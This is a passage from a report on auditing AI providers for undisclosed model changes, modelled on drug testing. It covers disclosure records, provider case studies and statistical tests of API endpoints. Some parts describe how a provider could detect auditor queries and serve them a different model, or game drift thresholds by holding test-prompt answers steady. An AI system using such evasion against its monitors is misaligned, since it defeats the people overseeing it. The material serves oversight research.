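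Cutoffs also reflect decisions about which innocent explanations to allow for. Poppy seeds contain morphine, and in 1998 the government raised the first-test cutoff for opiates from 300 to 2,000, largely to avoid accusing people who had eaten them. HHS's *Mandatory Guidelines for Federal Workplace Drug Testing Programs* (2023) raised the confirmation cutoff for morphine to 4,000 for tests of federal employees. Part 40 still sets it at 2,000.

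Immunoassays can give false positives. In 2001 Lindsey Baden and colleagues reported in *JAMA* that nine of 13 quinolone antibiotics could trigger a false positive on at least one of five commercial opiate tests, at the old cutoff of 300. In 2011 Casey and colleagues examined about 10,000 drug screens from a hospital emergency department. Of the 362 that were positive for amphetamines, 128 (35 per cent) failed confirmation, even though the false-positive rate among patients without amphetamines was only about 1.3 per cent. About two in five of the patients with false positives were taking bupropion, an antidepressant.

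Repeating the immunoassay would not have helped the patients on bupropion, because the drug would have triggered it again. Suppose 100 drug-free workers take a medicine that cross-reacts with the immunoassay. A second immunoassay of the same design would flag the same 100 people. A mass spectrometer that wrongly flags one sample in 1,000, for unrelated reasons, would flag 0.1 of them on average. The second method helps because it fails for different reasons than the first, and it helps less if they share a weakness.

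The usual form of mass spectrometry doesn't distinguish illegal methamphetamine from its mirror image, which some over-the-counter nasal inhalers contain, so a doctor may need to order a further test to tell them apart. Laboratories also test only for drugs on an official list, and Part 40 limits tests of DOT samples to five classes. Federal agencies began testing their own staff for fentanyl in July 2025, and DOT's *Procedures for Transportation Workplace Drug and Alcohol Testing Programs* (2025) proposed adding it for transport workers. The 2026 text of Part 40 still doesn't include it, so a driver who had taken only fentanyl would pass.

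### Fake and diluted samples

Because most workers give urine in private, laboratories check whether the sample is plausible human urine. They measure its acidity, look for chemicals that destroy traces of drugs, and measure creatinine, a waste product from muscle. If creatinine is below 20 milligrams per decilitre, they also measure specific gravity, the urine's density relative to water. A sample is "substituted" if creatinine is below 2 milligrams per decilitre and specific gravity is either at most 1.0010, close to plain water, or at least 1.0200. A substituted sample counts as refusing the test unless the worker has an acceptable medical explanation.

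Two separate portions must meet these criteria, but HHS lets laboratories use the same kind of creatinine test on both, so the second test does not help a worker whose urine is naturally very dilute. DOT used a creatinine limit of 5 until 2003, then lowered it to 2 after evidence that honest workers could fall below 5. The dispute continues. *USDOT seeks public input on proposed changes to drug-testing procedures* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) reports a petition for additional medical review of workers with abnormal samples.

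Trucking companies are more worried about cheating. In *FDA finalizes oral fluid drug testing following ATA advocacy*, their trade association points to a rise of more than 370 per cent in substituted samples between 2022 and 2023 among federally regulated workers. The underlying rates, from the large testing company Quest Diagnostics (2026), are low. They rose from about 17 to 80 samples per 100,000 and had fallen back to about 20 by 2025. The fall could mean that fewer workers cheated or that synthetic urine had improved, because laboratories can count only the fakes they recognise. HHS now allows, but does not require, laboratories to look for other substances that real urine should contain.

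Oral fluid is harder to fake because the collector watches the worker provide it. DOT approved it in 2023, but employers cannot use it until HHS has certified at least two laboratories, and as of May 2026 HHS had certified none. *FDA action clears major hurdle for DOT oral fluid drug testing* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) reports that the Food and Drug Administration removed a major obstacle to certification on 6 October 2026.

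### The medical review officer

The laboratory sends a confirmed positive result to a medical review officer, a licensed doctor trained in drug testing, and may not send it to the employer. The officer checks the paperwork and must normally speak to the worker before deciding. If the worker has a valid prescription that explains the result, the officer reports the test as negative. The employer normally learns of a positive only after the officer has upheld it. If the worker cannot be reached, the officer can uphold the result after ten days of documented attempts. The worker then has 60 days to show that illness or something else unavoidable prevented contact.

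A laboratory may not employ the doctor who reviews its results, recommend one to employers or share premises with one. However, the employer that ordered the test may have the doctor on its own staff, which leaves a possible conflict of interest.

No one knows how often review officers make mistakes. In 2023 HHS acknowledged that it had no system-wide way to identify officers who departed from its guidelines. It now requires review officers to report twice a year which positive results from federal agencies they overturned, but DOT's much larger programme is exempt.

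A worker can also have the second bottle tested at a different certified laboratory. That laboratory looks for the drug without applying the usual cutoff, because some of the drug may have broken down in storage. If the laboratory cannot find it, the officer cancels the test. Laboratories keep positive and suspect samples frozen for at least a year but do not have to keep negative ones, so nobody can retest a worker's old negative samples with better methods, the way Olympic officials retested athletes' samples from Beijing and London.

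### Blind samples that test the laboratory

Federal agencies check their laboratories by sending them blind samples, which look like workers' urine but have known contents. An agency adds at least 3 blind samples for every 100 real ones, up to 400 blind samples a year. About 75 per cent are free of drugs, 15 per cent contain a drug, and 10 per cent imitate tampering. The drug-positive samples have a drug concentration 1.5 to 2 times the cutoff for the first test, so they are not especially easy to detect. The collector writes made-up initials on the seals and mixes the samples in with real ones. If a result is wrong, the review officer contacts the laboratory, the maker of the sample and the collector to find out who made the mistake. HHS investigates if the cause is not obvious.

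DOT also required blind samples, at 3 per cent from 1990 and 1 per cent from 2001, until January 2018. It expected to save at least $3.1 million a year by ending the requirement. In its 2017 proposal, DOT reported that it had identified no problems with laboratory false positives since its 2000 rule, and that the discrepancies brought to its attention came from the makers of the blind samples. This is good evidence that false positives were uncommon, but a single agency's blind samples cannot establish a very low rate. If a laboratory correctly clears all 300 drug-free samples in a year, the agency can be 95 per cent confident only that the false-positive rate is below about 1 per cent. Showing that it is below 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 samples.

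Laboratories also receive test samples from the certification programme every quarter, but they usually know they are being tested and could take extra care. To stay certified, a laboratory must correctly identify at least 90 per cent of the drug challenges, and HHS allows no false positives.

### Detection windows, positive tests and deterrence

How far back a test can detect drug use depends on the type of sample. According to Quest Diagnostics' *One in Five American Workers Tested Had a Positive Hair Drug Test* (2026), oral fluid typically reveals use within the past few hours, urine within several days and hair over about 90 days. Hair takes about a week to grow clear of the scalp, so a hair test can miss the most recent use. Heavy cannabis users can test positive in urine for weeks.

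In 2025, 19.1 per cent of Quest's hair tests in the general workforce were positive, compared with 5.5 per cent of urine tests and 5.2 per cent of oral fluid tests. Hair's longer detection window probably explains much of the difference, but the employers and workers also differ. Window length alone can't explain the cannabis results, because the positive rate was 11.1 per cent in oral fluid and 4.4 per cent in urine, even though oral fluid has the shorter window.

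Workers under federal rules tested positive less often, in 2.2 per cent of urine tests. The rate was 2.0 per cent for random tests and 12.5 per cent for tests prompted by a specific suspicion. As in French doping control, targeted tests were positive more often than random ones, but random tests also show how common drug use is among workers whom nobody suspects.

Testing may also discourage drug use. In Quest's figures for the whole workforce, the share of positive urine tests fell from 12.7 per cent in 1989 to 3.5 per cent in 2010, then rose to 4.3 per cent by 2025. Some workers may have stopped using drugs because of the tests, but others may have moved to employers who did not test, and drug use among the public also changed. In a better comparison from 1999, Stephen Mehay and Rosalie Pacula found that drug use was significantly lower among US military personnel than among civilians after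 the armed forces introduced strict testing, but not before. Their data came from surveys, which could also count users whom tests missed, though service members had more reason than civilians to lie.

City transit provides less clear evidence on whether more frequent testing deters more people. FTA's *Prevention of Alcohol Misuse and Prohibited Drug Use in Transit Operations* (2026), a notice from the Federal Transit Administration, explains that the agency can halve the random testing rate to 25 per cent if violations stay below 1 per cent for two years. The agency did so in 2007, then restored the 50 per cent rate for 2019 after violations exceeded 1 per cent in 2017. Despite the increase in testing, the positive rate was still 1.23 per cent in 2023 and 1.24 per cent in 2024. But DOT had added four opioids to the list of tested drugs in 2018, so the later figures count drugs that the earlier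 ones left out.

### What carries over to AI

Several practices from doping control and workplace testing have a counterpart in the monitoring of AI systems.

| Practice | Counterpart for AI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced tests | Queries from ordinary customer accounts at unpredictable times | The provider may recognise them |
| Individual baselines | An endpoint's own earlier answers | The system may have changed before the record began |
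| Stored samples | Dated prompts and answers, with preserved weights and configuration | Saved answers cover only the questions someone asked |
| Split samples | A second set of answers, collected and sealed by another tester | The system may change between the two sets |
| Independent review | A reviewer with no financial tie to the tester or the provider | Few people have the expertise and the access |
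| Declared exemptions | A dated notice of each change, confidential if necessary | The notice may be too vague to explain the alarm |
| Blind samples | Unlabelled answers from unchanged and deliberately altered models | Artificial changes may be easier to detect than real ones |

A model's stored answers are much less informative than stored urine. A frozen urine sample still contains molecules that nobody looked for at the time. But if an auditor asked a model only about arithmetic, even better tests couldn't later determine from those answers how it would have replied to a question about explosives. Finding that out would require saved copies of the model's weights and configuration.

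Athletes generally apply for a medical exemption in advance, whereas workers can show a prescription after a positive test. The worker's explanation is still credible because a doctor and a pharmacy dated the prescription before the test. An AI provider that explains a change only after an alarm has no such outside record unless it has already filed a notice with someone else. Advance notice would also let a provider keep a security fix confidential without raising suspicion.

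Independent reviewers could work for public bodies or private firms. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries. They found that public bodies did more of the work where information was sensitive, checks were expensive, and failures could seriously harm outsiders. For AI, they recommended that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical evaluations, especially those that need more than black-box access. Private auditors could do most other testing under public oversight. The study describes how industries divide this work but does not measure which arrangement catches more violations, so it is better evidence of what is practicable than of what works best.

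Blind samples may be the easiest practice to copy. An organisation could send a testing laboratory unlabelled pairs of answer sets, some from the same model and others from a model before and after a small fine-tune. Counting the laboratory's mistakes would give direct estimates of its false-positive rate and power, which anti-doping critics have long wanted for sport.

### Where the comparison fails

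Model weights can be checked against an exact record, whereas doping control has no exact description of what an athlete's blood should contain. The weights are a file, and a computer can calculate a short code from them, called a cryptographic hash, that will almost certainly change if anyone alters even one digit. An inspector with access to the file can therefore check whether its hash matches the declared one, with no natural variation to allow for and no cutoff to dispute. But converting the weights to another file format also changes the hash, even if the model behaves identically.

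An outside AI auditor is in a weaker position than a drug tester. A worker can swap a sample but cannot control the laboratory's mass spectrometer, whereas an AI provider runs the computers that generate the answers and sees every query. The provider could recognise an auditor's account or a standard list of prompts and send those requests to the original model while everyone else gets a cheaper one. Volkswagen did something similar with software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced its diesel cars' pollution during them. Measurements on ordinary roads helped to expose the company in 2015.

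Most changes to AI systems are lawful, and many are improvements. A provider can usually retrain its model or edit the system prompt as long as it meets any duty to disclose the change, whereas a banned steroid remains banned even if the athlete announces it. An auditor who finds a difference has to check what the provider declared and what it was obliged to declare, because even a change detected with certainty may not be wrongdoing. Honesty should also be easier than in sport, because a provider can often avoid an accusation by publishing a dated note.

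AI auditing also differs from workplace testing in scale. Random selection makes sense when an agency has to monitor millions of workers and can't afford to test them all every week. There are few large AI providers, so an auditor can test every one of them daily, but an unnoticed change can reach millions of users at once. Those users may not all get the same system, so the auditor has to vary accounts, countries and languages as well as dates. Having so few providers also means there is little population data like that used to set the starting range for a new athlete's biological passport. An endpoint's normal range therefore has to come mainly from its own answers, and an auditor can collect thousands of those in an afternoon.

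## Setting the reference: what a provider must declare and preserve

An auditor who collects thousands of answers from an endpoint on Monday and finds a different pattern on Friday can show that something changed. To call the change unauthorised, the auditor also needs a record, made before Friday, of the system the provider had approved. Without that record, the provider can claim that Friday's system is the approved one and Monday's was a temporary experiment, and nobody outside the company can prove otherwise.

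A change can be authorised but undisclosed, as when managers approve a new filter and tell nobody. If an employee rewrites the system prompt without permission, the provider can recognise the edit as unauthorised only by comparing it with the approved prompt. The provider therefore needs an internal record of approvals, and outsiders need a dated version of that record that the provider cannot secretly change.

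### What the record should contain

A hash of the weights identifies the model file exactly but leaves out the configuration. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes two products with the same underlying weights, so a record containing only the weight hash would not distinguish them. Mythos 5, which only vetted partners can use, lacks some of the filters in Fable 5. When a Fable 5 filter detects a cybersecurity request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks, while Mythos 5 scores far higher.

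A usable record needs an entry for each part of the system that can change the answers.

| Item | What the provider records | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A hash of every file, including any LoRA additions | Has the provider retrained or replaced the model? |
| Precision | The number format in which the weights run | Could quantisation explain a small shift? |
| System prompt | The full text for each product | Did new instructions cause the new behaviour? |
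| Filters | The version and threshold of each classifier, and what happens when it flags a request | Did the model refuse, or did a filter step in? |
| Routing | The models that may answer, and the rules for choosing one | Which model's evaluation applies to this answer? |
| Sampling and effort | Default temperature, token cutoffs and reasoning effort | Is the model doing less work than before? |
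| Tools and software | Search and other tools, the serving software and the type of chip | Could a technical upgrade explain the difference? |
| Dates | When staff approved each version and when each group of users started to get it | Which version produced a saved answer? |
| Evaluation | The snapshot, configuration and settings behind each published score | Do the scores describe what users get? |

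The last entry is harder to fill in than it looks. According to the Fable 5 card, the evaluations used the final snapshots unless otherwise specified. Much of the testing for biological and chemical weapons risk used an earlier snapshot that Anthropic prepared without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. This is sensible because refusals can hide what a model knows. But Anthropic did not directly compare that snapshot with the final one, and only expected their dangerous abilities to be broadly similar.

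Some safety results also depend on the system prompt. Anthropic found that the new model did worse than the previous one in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and had room for improvement in some areas of child safety. The company largely dealt with these problems by updating the system prompt of claude.ai, its chat website. A business that builds its own product on the model writes its own system prompt, so its users may not benefit from the update.

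Reasoning effort matters for the same reason. OpenAI said in its launch post for GPT-6 Astra that each score was the highest achieved at any effort setting. A customer who uses a lower setting may therefore get worse results from an unchanged model. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reported that the company had raised some published scores without announcing it. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune that Astra's system card did not always properly explain how OpenAI had run the tests.

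Later that month, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, its set of health questions, because it had misconfigured the earlier evaluations. OpenAI recorded the correction in a dated entry in the system card's change log. An auditor who had used the original scores as a reference might have mistaken the corrected scores for a sign that the model had changed. Auditors therefore need dated copies of both the system and its evaluation documents.

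Providers have good reason to keep parts of the record confidential. A published filter threshold, for example, helps people get around the filter. Providers can file these parts with a regulator or another independent body. They can also publish a dated hash of the confidential text and later show the text to an auditor, who recalculates the hash to check that nobody has altered it. For short entries, the provider should add a long random string before hashing, because outsiders could otherwise hash likely texts until one matched.

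A hash can identify an old system but can't recreate it, so the provider also has to preserve the weights, the configuration and the software that ran them. Storage is a minor cost because a trillion weights at 8 bits each take up about one terabyte. Security is a bigger concern, since every preserved copy is another copy that someone could steal.

Each host needs its own record, because companies that serve the same model don't change or retire it at the same time. Abraham and Bucknall give the example of Claude 3 Haiku, which Anthropic withdrew from its own service on 20 April 2026. Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September, 143 days later.

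### What providers disclose today

Abraham and Bucknall built the Silent Updates Scorecard, published in August 2026, to measure how much of this information is public. It covers nine companies that offer their own models through an API (application programming interface), which lets other software send requests to a model: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. It also covers seven hosts, which run models from several developers. The scorecard scored the nine providers out of 37 points on 29 questions about topics such as version names, change logs, the retirement of old models and safety evaluations. Another four questions applied only to hosts.

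One person scored all the companies, using public documents and ordinary API access, and saved the source passage behind each score. Where a company had changed its documents, the rater used Internet Archive copies from up to a year earlier. A co-author then checked whether the evidence justified the scores but did not score the companies separately, so there is no measure of how often two raters would disagree.

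The nine providers averaged 16.4 points, or 44 per cent of the maximum. Most published a good deal about safety, but few connected it to a particular model version.

| Practice | Providers |
|---|---|
| Gives models dated or otherwise versioned names | 9 of 9 |
| Keeps a public change log | 8 of 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Documents a fixed snapshot that customers can select | 5 of 9 |
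| Lists which snapshot each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
| Marks safety-relevant changes in the change log | 2 of 9 |
| Names the exact snapshot it evaluated | 1 of 9 |
| Lets an outsider link an API response to its evaluation | 0 of 9 |
| Ties its content policy to a model version | 0 of 9 |
| Identifies the snapshot behind its chatbot | 0 of 7 |

OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, for example, does not specify which snapshot produced its safety results. It reports them for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", whereas the API offers dated snapshots such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". Anthropic was the only company to name an evaluated snapshot, and Abraham and Bucknall count this as partial because some of the company's results were the highest scores across several internal versions.

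The score of zero for linking responses to evaluations partly reflects a demanding standard. The scoring guide requires only that an outsider can connect the model to an evaluation using public information. But in their analysis, Abraham and Bucknall also want a way to verify that the weights, system prompt and filters in use match the evaluated ones, since the model name in a response is only the provider's claim. Better documents could satisfy the scoring guide, but verification requires technical evidence from inside the provider, such as a record signed by the hardware of what it is running.

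Relying on a single rater weakens the total scores more than the zeros, because the rater searched for counterexamples wherever every company scored zero. The ranking is much less secure, since a single point is worth almost 3 percentage points. OpenAI leads on points, 23 to Cohere's 22, but Cohere leads on percentage, 62.9 to 62.2, because two questions about chatbots did not apply to it. The paper also gives both three and four as the number of providers that document behaviour changes in existing models. The scores measure only public disclosure, so a low-scoring company may still keep excellent internal records.

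*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* found similar gaps in the documents of seven developers and six hosts. The documents did not consistently name the evaluated version, show customers which version was answering, or explain when a change in behaviour would lead to a new evaluation.

Two hosts show that more disclosure is practical. Together AI publishes the numerical precision it uses for individual models. Replicate identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available, so an evaluator can record the hash and return to the same version months later. Customers still have to trust Replicate to run the version that matches the hash, because they cannot compute the hash of files on Replicate's servers themselves. A large chat service would also need hashes for its filters, prompts and routing rules.

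### When a change should trigger a declaration

A provider that adjusts its filters every week can't repeat a full safety evaluation each time. Abraham and Bucknall therefore propose three triggers, each with a different duty.

The capability trigger applies if a change moves benchmark scores beyond a set limit, significantly alters how the model refuses a fixed set of unsafe requests, or gives it a new dangerous ability. The provider would then have to repeat the full safety evaluation. The drift trigger applies if answers to a large, fixed set of prompts move beyond a calibrated threshold while the model's name stays the same, as when a model becomes less reliable at producing a required data format. The provider would then have to update its documentation.

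The component trigger applies whenever the provider edits a part of the deployed system, such as the system prompt, a filter, a routing rule or the available tools. The provider would have to disclose the edit in a log within a fixed period, even if no test score changed. This would cover Anthropic's retrained biology classifier, which sent far fewer questions to a weaker model without any change to either model's weights.

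Abraham and Bucknall offer their numerical thresholds only as illustrations. The version a provider compares each update with matters as much as the threshold. Suppose a 5-point drop on a safety test triggers a new evaluation, and each of four updates lowers the score by 2 points. If the provider compares each update with the one before, it never triggers a new evaluation, although the score has fallen 8 points in total. If it compares each update with the last fully evaluated version, the third update triggers one.

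A provider that knows the test prompts can also game a threshold by keeping its answers to them stable while the system's other behavior drifts. Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge this and suggest changing the prompts regularly or letting qualified outsiders test with secret ones, which they expect to reduce the problem but not eliminate it. The component trigger is less vulnerable because it depends on whether the provider edited a component, not on test scores. But outsiders can't easily tell when a log entry is missing, and hundreds of entries about trivial edits could make the important ones hard to find.

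Another option is to agree in advance on limits for some changes. For example, a provider could file a plan to retrain its biology filter every month, naming the test questions and the share of dangerous requests the filter may let through and of harmless ones it may block. An update within those limits would need only a dated log entry, while one outside them would need a new evaluation. The provider could still make urgent fixes quickly, but it could not choose the pass mark after seeing the results.

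### How existing rules define a significant change

The European Union's AI Act sets documentation, transparency and monitoring duties for developers of general-purpose models, with further duties for models that pose systemic risk. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) spells out these duties in measures on documentation, monitoring and reporting updates. According to Abraham and Bucknall, such frameworks often require action after a "material" or "substantial" change without clearly defining either term. Two providers could therefore make the same change and disagree about whether they had to report it.

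The European Commission's guidelines include an indicative threshold, based on computing power, for when a modification counts as substantial under Article 25 of the Act. The threshold works mainly for fine-tuning, where the computing power used can be measured, and is a poor guide to how much the model's behaviour has changed. Rewriting the system prompt requires no training, so it could never reach the threshold, even if the new prompt told the model to ignore every safety rule. Abraham and Bucknall designed their capability trigger to fill this gap by starting a re-evaluation under Article 55, which covers models with systemic risk.

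Companies' own policies can leave similar room for judgement. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic must publish a risk analysis if a new model is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. This requirement depends on gains in capability, so it would not cover a weakened filter on an existing model, although that could also make the system more dangerous. Anthropic also publishes a system card with each major model release.

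Abraham and Bucknall expect providers to object to the expense, the greater exposure to audits and the loss of flexibility that stricter rules would bring. They point out that aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices already have formal requirements to disclose and re-evaluate changes. This shows that industries can have such duties and still develop their technology, though few of those industries change a product in use as often as AI providers do.

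### Claude Fable 5: limits that users could not see

The hidden limits in Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, are a hard test for the definition of an undisclosed change.

*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) preserves the original wording of the system card's paragraph on advanced AI development. The paragraph described limits on requests about, for example, designing AI chips or building systems to train large models. It named prompt modification, steering vectors and parameter-efficient fine-tuning as possible ways to apply these limits. Steering vectors are sets of numbers added to a model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction, and LoRA is one form of parameter-efficient fine-tuning. Anthropic expected the limits to affect fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations.

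These limits were part of the system from its release and the dated card described them, so they were not an undisclosed change. But the card introduced the methods only as examples, which is too vague for a reference and can hide undeclared changes. If Fable 5 gave a poor answer about chip design, the cause could have been the declared limits, an undeclared switch to lower precision or ordinary random variation.

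Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes Anthropic's explanation for hiding the limits. The company said that people can probe visible safeguards, so these take time to make robust. Invisible ones could be narrower, which let it release the model quickly with very few false positives. Hiding safeguards does have an advantage, because an attacker learns from each visible refusal that an attempt has failed. But users could not report false positives they could not see, so outsiders had little way to check how rare these errors were.

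When Anthropic agreed to make the safeguards visible, a spokesperson apologised and told Goldman that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers. In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request now goes to an Opus model, and the user sees which model answered. The main API blocks flagged requests by default and returns a reason. Developers can instead choose to have these requests switch automatically to another model, and the response then records the switch. An auditor can use these notices to separate affected answers from the rest.

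The correction also shows why a document's date is not enough. The revised card's change log is dated 11 June, but Anthropic announced that the visible safeguards would start "this week", with one API feature following within days. An auditor comparing answers from that week would need to know when the change reached each product. The new description also replaced the old one in the card, so checking what Anthropic originally declared requires an earlier copy or a quotation such as Willison's.

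### GPT-6 Luna: a disclosed update with lower scores

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT and the Go plan, to make its answers shorter and less flattering. OpenAI announced the update in its release notes, according to Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* It also published an addendum to the model's system card comparing the new version with the one from 7 October. According to Infobae (2026), the new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of the company's measures, though fewer than the August model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The new version also scored lower on every health test in the addendum's tables.

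| Measure | 7 October version | 29 October version |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, adjusted for length | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.73 | 48.68 |
| Average answer length, in characters | 3,361 | 2,970 |

Chance alone probably doesn't explain the drop on MentalHealthBench, OpenAI's test of mental health situations. The addendum gives a standard error of about 0.97 points for the new version. If the old version's score was equally uncertain and the errors were independent, the standard error of the difference is 0.97 × √2, or about 1.37. The drop of 3.05 points is 2.2 times that standard error. A difference at least this large, in either direction, would occur by chance about 3 per cent of the time.

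OpenAI disclosed this change by naming the model, dating both versions and publishing an evaluation of the new one. A provider may reasonably accept lower scores in exchange for something else, such as less flattery. Whether a capability trigger would have required a full re-evaluation depends on its threshold, since two of the five health scores fell by more than 3 points but none fell by 5.

The disclosure was still incomplete as a reference. OpenAI showed the factual error rates only in a chart, without the exact figures an auditor would need for a precise comparison. It also kept the model's name, which already covered more than one system. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* say that the GPT-6 Luna introduced in September for its Work and Codex tools was separate from the models in ordinary chats, and that the October release left Work and Codex unchanged.

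Two months earlier, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) had labelled two versions of GPT-5.6 Luna, both in use, "July" and "August". Month labels would not distinguish the versions of GPT-6 Luna, which had two in October alone.

Even a full date may not identify which model a user received. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the system card for the earlier October version, is dated 7 October, but the rollout to free users began the next day. An auditor who collected reference answers through a free account on 7 October would probably have recorded the previous model's answers.

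An auditor also needs to know where to look for the announcement. At the end of October, the general ChatGPT release notes listed new usage allowances under 29 October but not the Luna update. OpenAI also publishes separate release notes for its models, which include dated updates to models whose names stayed the same, such as GPT-5.2 Instant in February 2026. An auditor has to watch both sets of notes and the system cards. Software could do this more reliably if providers published their change logs in a machine-readable format, but only two of the nine companies on the scorecard did.

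## Testing from outside with ordinary queries

An outside auditor can look for unannounced changes by sending prompts to a provider's endpoint and comparing the answers with a reference. The endpoint's own earlier answers can reveal changes made since the auditor collected them. If a host has served an altered model from the first day, the auditor needs answers from a trusted copy of the original model, which usually means the developer must have published the weights, as Meta did for its Llama models.

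The best method depends on what the auditor can access. Model Equality Testing and the rank-based uniformity test compare whole answers, ideally with those of a trusted copy of the model. Log probability tracking and border-input tracking examine a single output token and compare an endpoint's results with its own earlier ones. These two methods are cheap enough to repeat every hour at hundreds of endpoints.

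### Comparing two sets of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares two samples of text. The auditor sends the same prompts several times to the endpoint and to the reference, then measures how similar the answers are within each set and between the sets. If both sets come from the same model, an endpoint answer should resemble the reference answers about as much as those answers resemble one another.

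The distance between the sets is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD = (average similarity within the reference set) + (average similarity within the endpoint set) − 2 × (average similarity between the sets).

The similarity of two answers is the number of positions at which they have the same token. Suppose the reference gives "the cat sat" and "the cat ran", while the endpoint gives "the dog sat" and "the dog ran". The two answers in each set agree at two positions. A reference answer and an endpoint answer agree at 1.5 positions on average, so the MMD is 2 + 2 − 2 × 1.5 = 1. Two samples from the same model would have an MMD of zero on average.

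Two small samples can also differ by chance. To measure how much, the auditor repeatedly draws two sets of answers from the reference model and calculates the MMD between them. If only 1 per cent of these pairs are at least as far apart as the endpoint's and the reference model's samples, the *p*-value is 0.01. Gao and colleagues also tried counting only identical answers as similar, but this test had much less power because long answers almost never repeat exactly in a small sample.

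The researchers tested the method on five open models, using 25 prompts that each asked the model to continue a Wikipedia passage. With an average of 10 answers per prompt, each of up to 50 tokens, the median power was 77.4 per cent at a false-positive rate of 5 per cent. The altered models included quantised versions and versions with a watermark, a slight bias in word choice that lets software recognise the text. The test was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit arithmetic.

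The test could also detect fine-tuning on a subject unrelated to its prompts. After the researchers trained a Llama model on 1,000 examples of computer code, its continuations of Wikipedia text differed enough for the test to detect the change more than half the time. An auditor therefore doesn't always have to guess what a provider has trained a model on to detect that it has changed.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints at which nine companies served Llama models. Each audit cost less than $1. An endpoint failed only if its answers differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions of Meta's weights. Eleven failed, when fewer than one would be expected to fail by chance. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test. On prompts from Wikipedia, its Llama 3 8B gave answers that differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as the answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5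 Turbo did. Coding and general instruction prompts exposed more differences than the Wikipedia prompts, so auditors should include the tasks that matter most to users.

One of the three researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses his connection to the company and states that the team did not share the work with any tested provider before publication. All of Azure's and Deepinfra's endpoints also passed.

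### Ranking answers against a local copy

Trivial differences in text can set off a test. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, ran an MMD test on a Mistral model served by Hugging Face, and it raised an alarm every time. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each answer, which moved every later character by one position. When the researchers put the space back, the alarm rate fell to 21 per cent.

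Their own method is less sensitive to formatting but requires a local copy of the model. For each of 100 prompts, the auditor collects one answer from the endpoint and 100 from the local copy. The auditor then uses the local copy to score how unusual each answer is. A token has rank 1 if the local copy gives it the highest probability at that point in the text, rank 2 if the second highest, and so on. The answer's score is the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks.

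Next, the auditor finds where the endpoint's answer falls among the 100 local ones. If it scores higher than 90 of them, its percentile is 0.90. For an unchanged model, the 100 percentiles should cover the range from 0 to 1 evenly. The Cramér–von Mises test measures how uneven they are. If *r*₁ to *r*ₙ are the percentiles in ascending order, then

*ω*² = 1/(12*n*) + Σᵢ ((2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) − *r*ᵢ)².

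Percentiles of 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875 are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and give 0.02. Percentiles of 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95 give 0.61, because the endpoint's answers consistently contain less likely tokens than most of the local ones. The auditor raises an alarm if an identical model would produce a value this high less than 5 per cent of the time.

The auditor sends the endpoint only 100 short questions. Each appears once and can come from real conversations, so the test resembles normal traffic. The auditor also has to generate 10,000 answers locally for comparison, which is most of the work. Zhu and colleagues did this on a single graphics chip for models of up to 11 billion weights, but the largest open models would need far more hardware.

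The researchers measured the test's power by replacing a share of the endpoint's answers with answers from an altered model. They varied the share from none to all and averaged the power over this range. A test that raised alarms at random 5 per cent of the time would score 0.05.

| Altered model | Rank-based test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Mistral, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 |
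| Gemma, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Llama, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Gemma, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 |

The rank-based test was better at detecting 4-bit quantisation, but for two of the three 8-bit models it did no better than random alarms. It was much better at detecting a hidden system prompt designed to defeat the model's safety training, with scores of 0.86 to 0.90. It also detected LoRA fine-tuning on 500 examples within the first pass through the data.

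On the commercial endpoints, the test raised an alarm 96 per cent of the time for a Llama model served by Nebius and 99 per cent for the same model served by Novita. As a control, the researchers ran the model on a different type of Nvidia chip, and the test raised an alarm 9.4 per cent of the time instead of the intended 5. Hardware may therefore have contributed to the alarms at Nebius and Novita, but this change of chip had far too small an effect to explain them.

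### Tracking log probabilities

Outsiders have no local copy of a closed model such as GPT-4.1, but they can compare the endpoint's current responses with its earlier ones. Chauvin and colleagues send the one-letter prompt "x" and request one token of output, along with the log probabilities of the most likely candidates. A single prompt is often enough because retraining or compression usually affects the whole model, which shifts the probabilities after almost any prompt.

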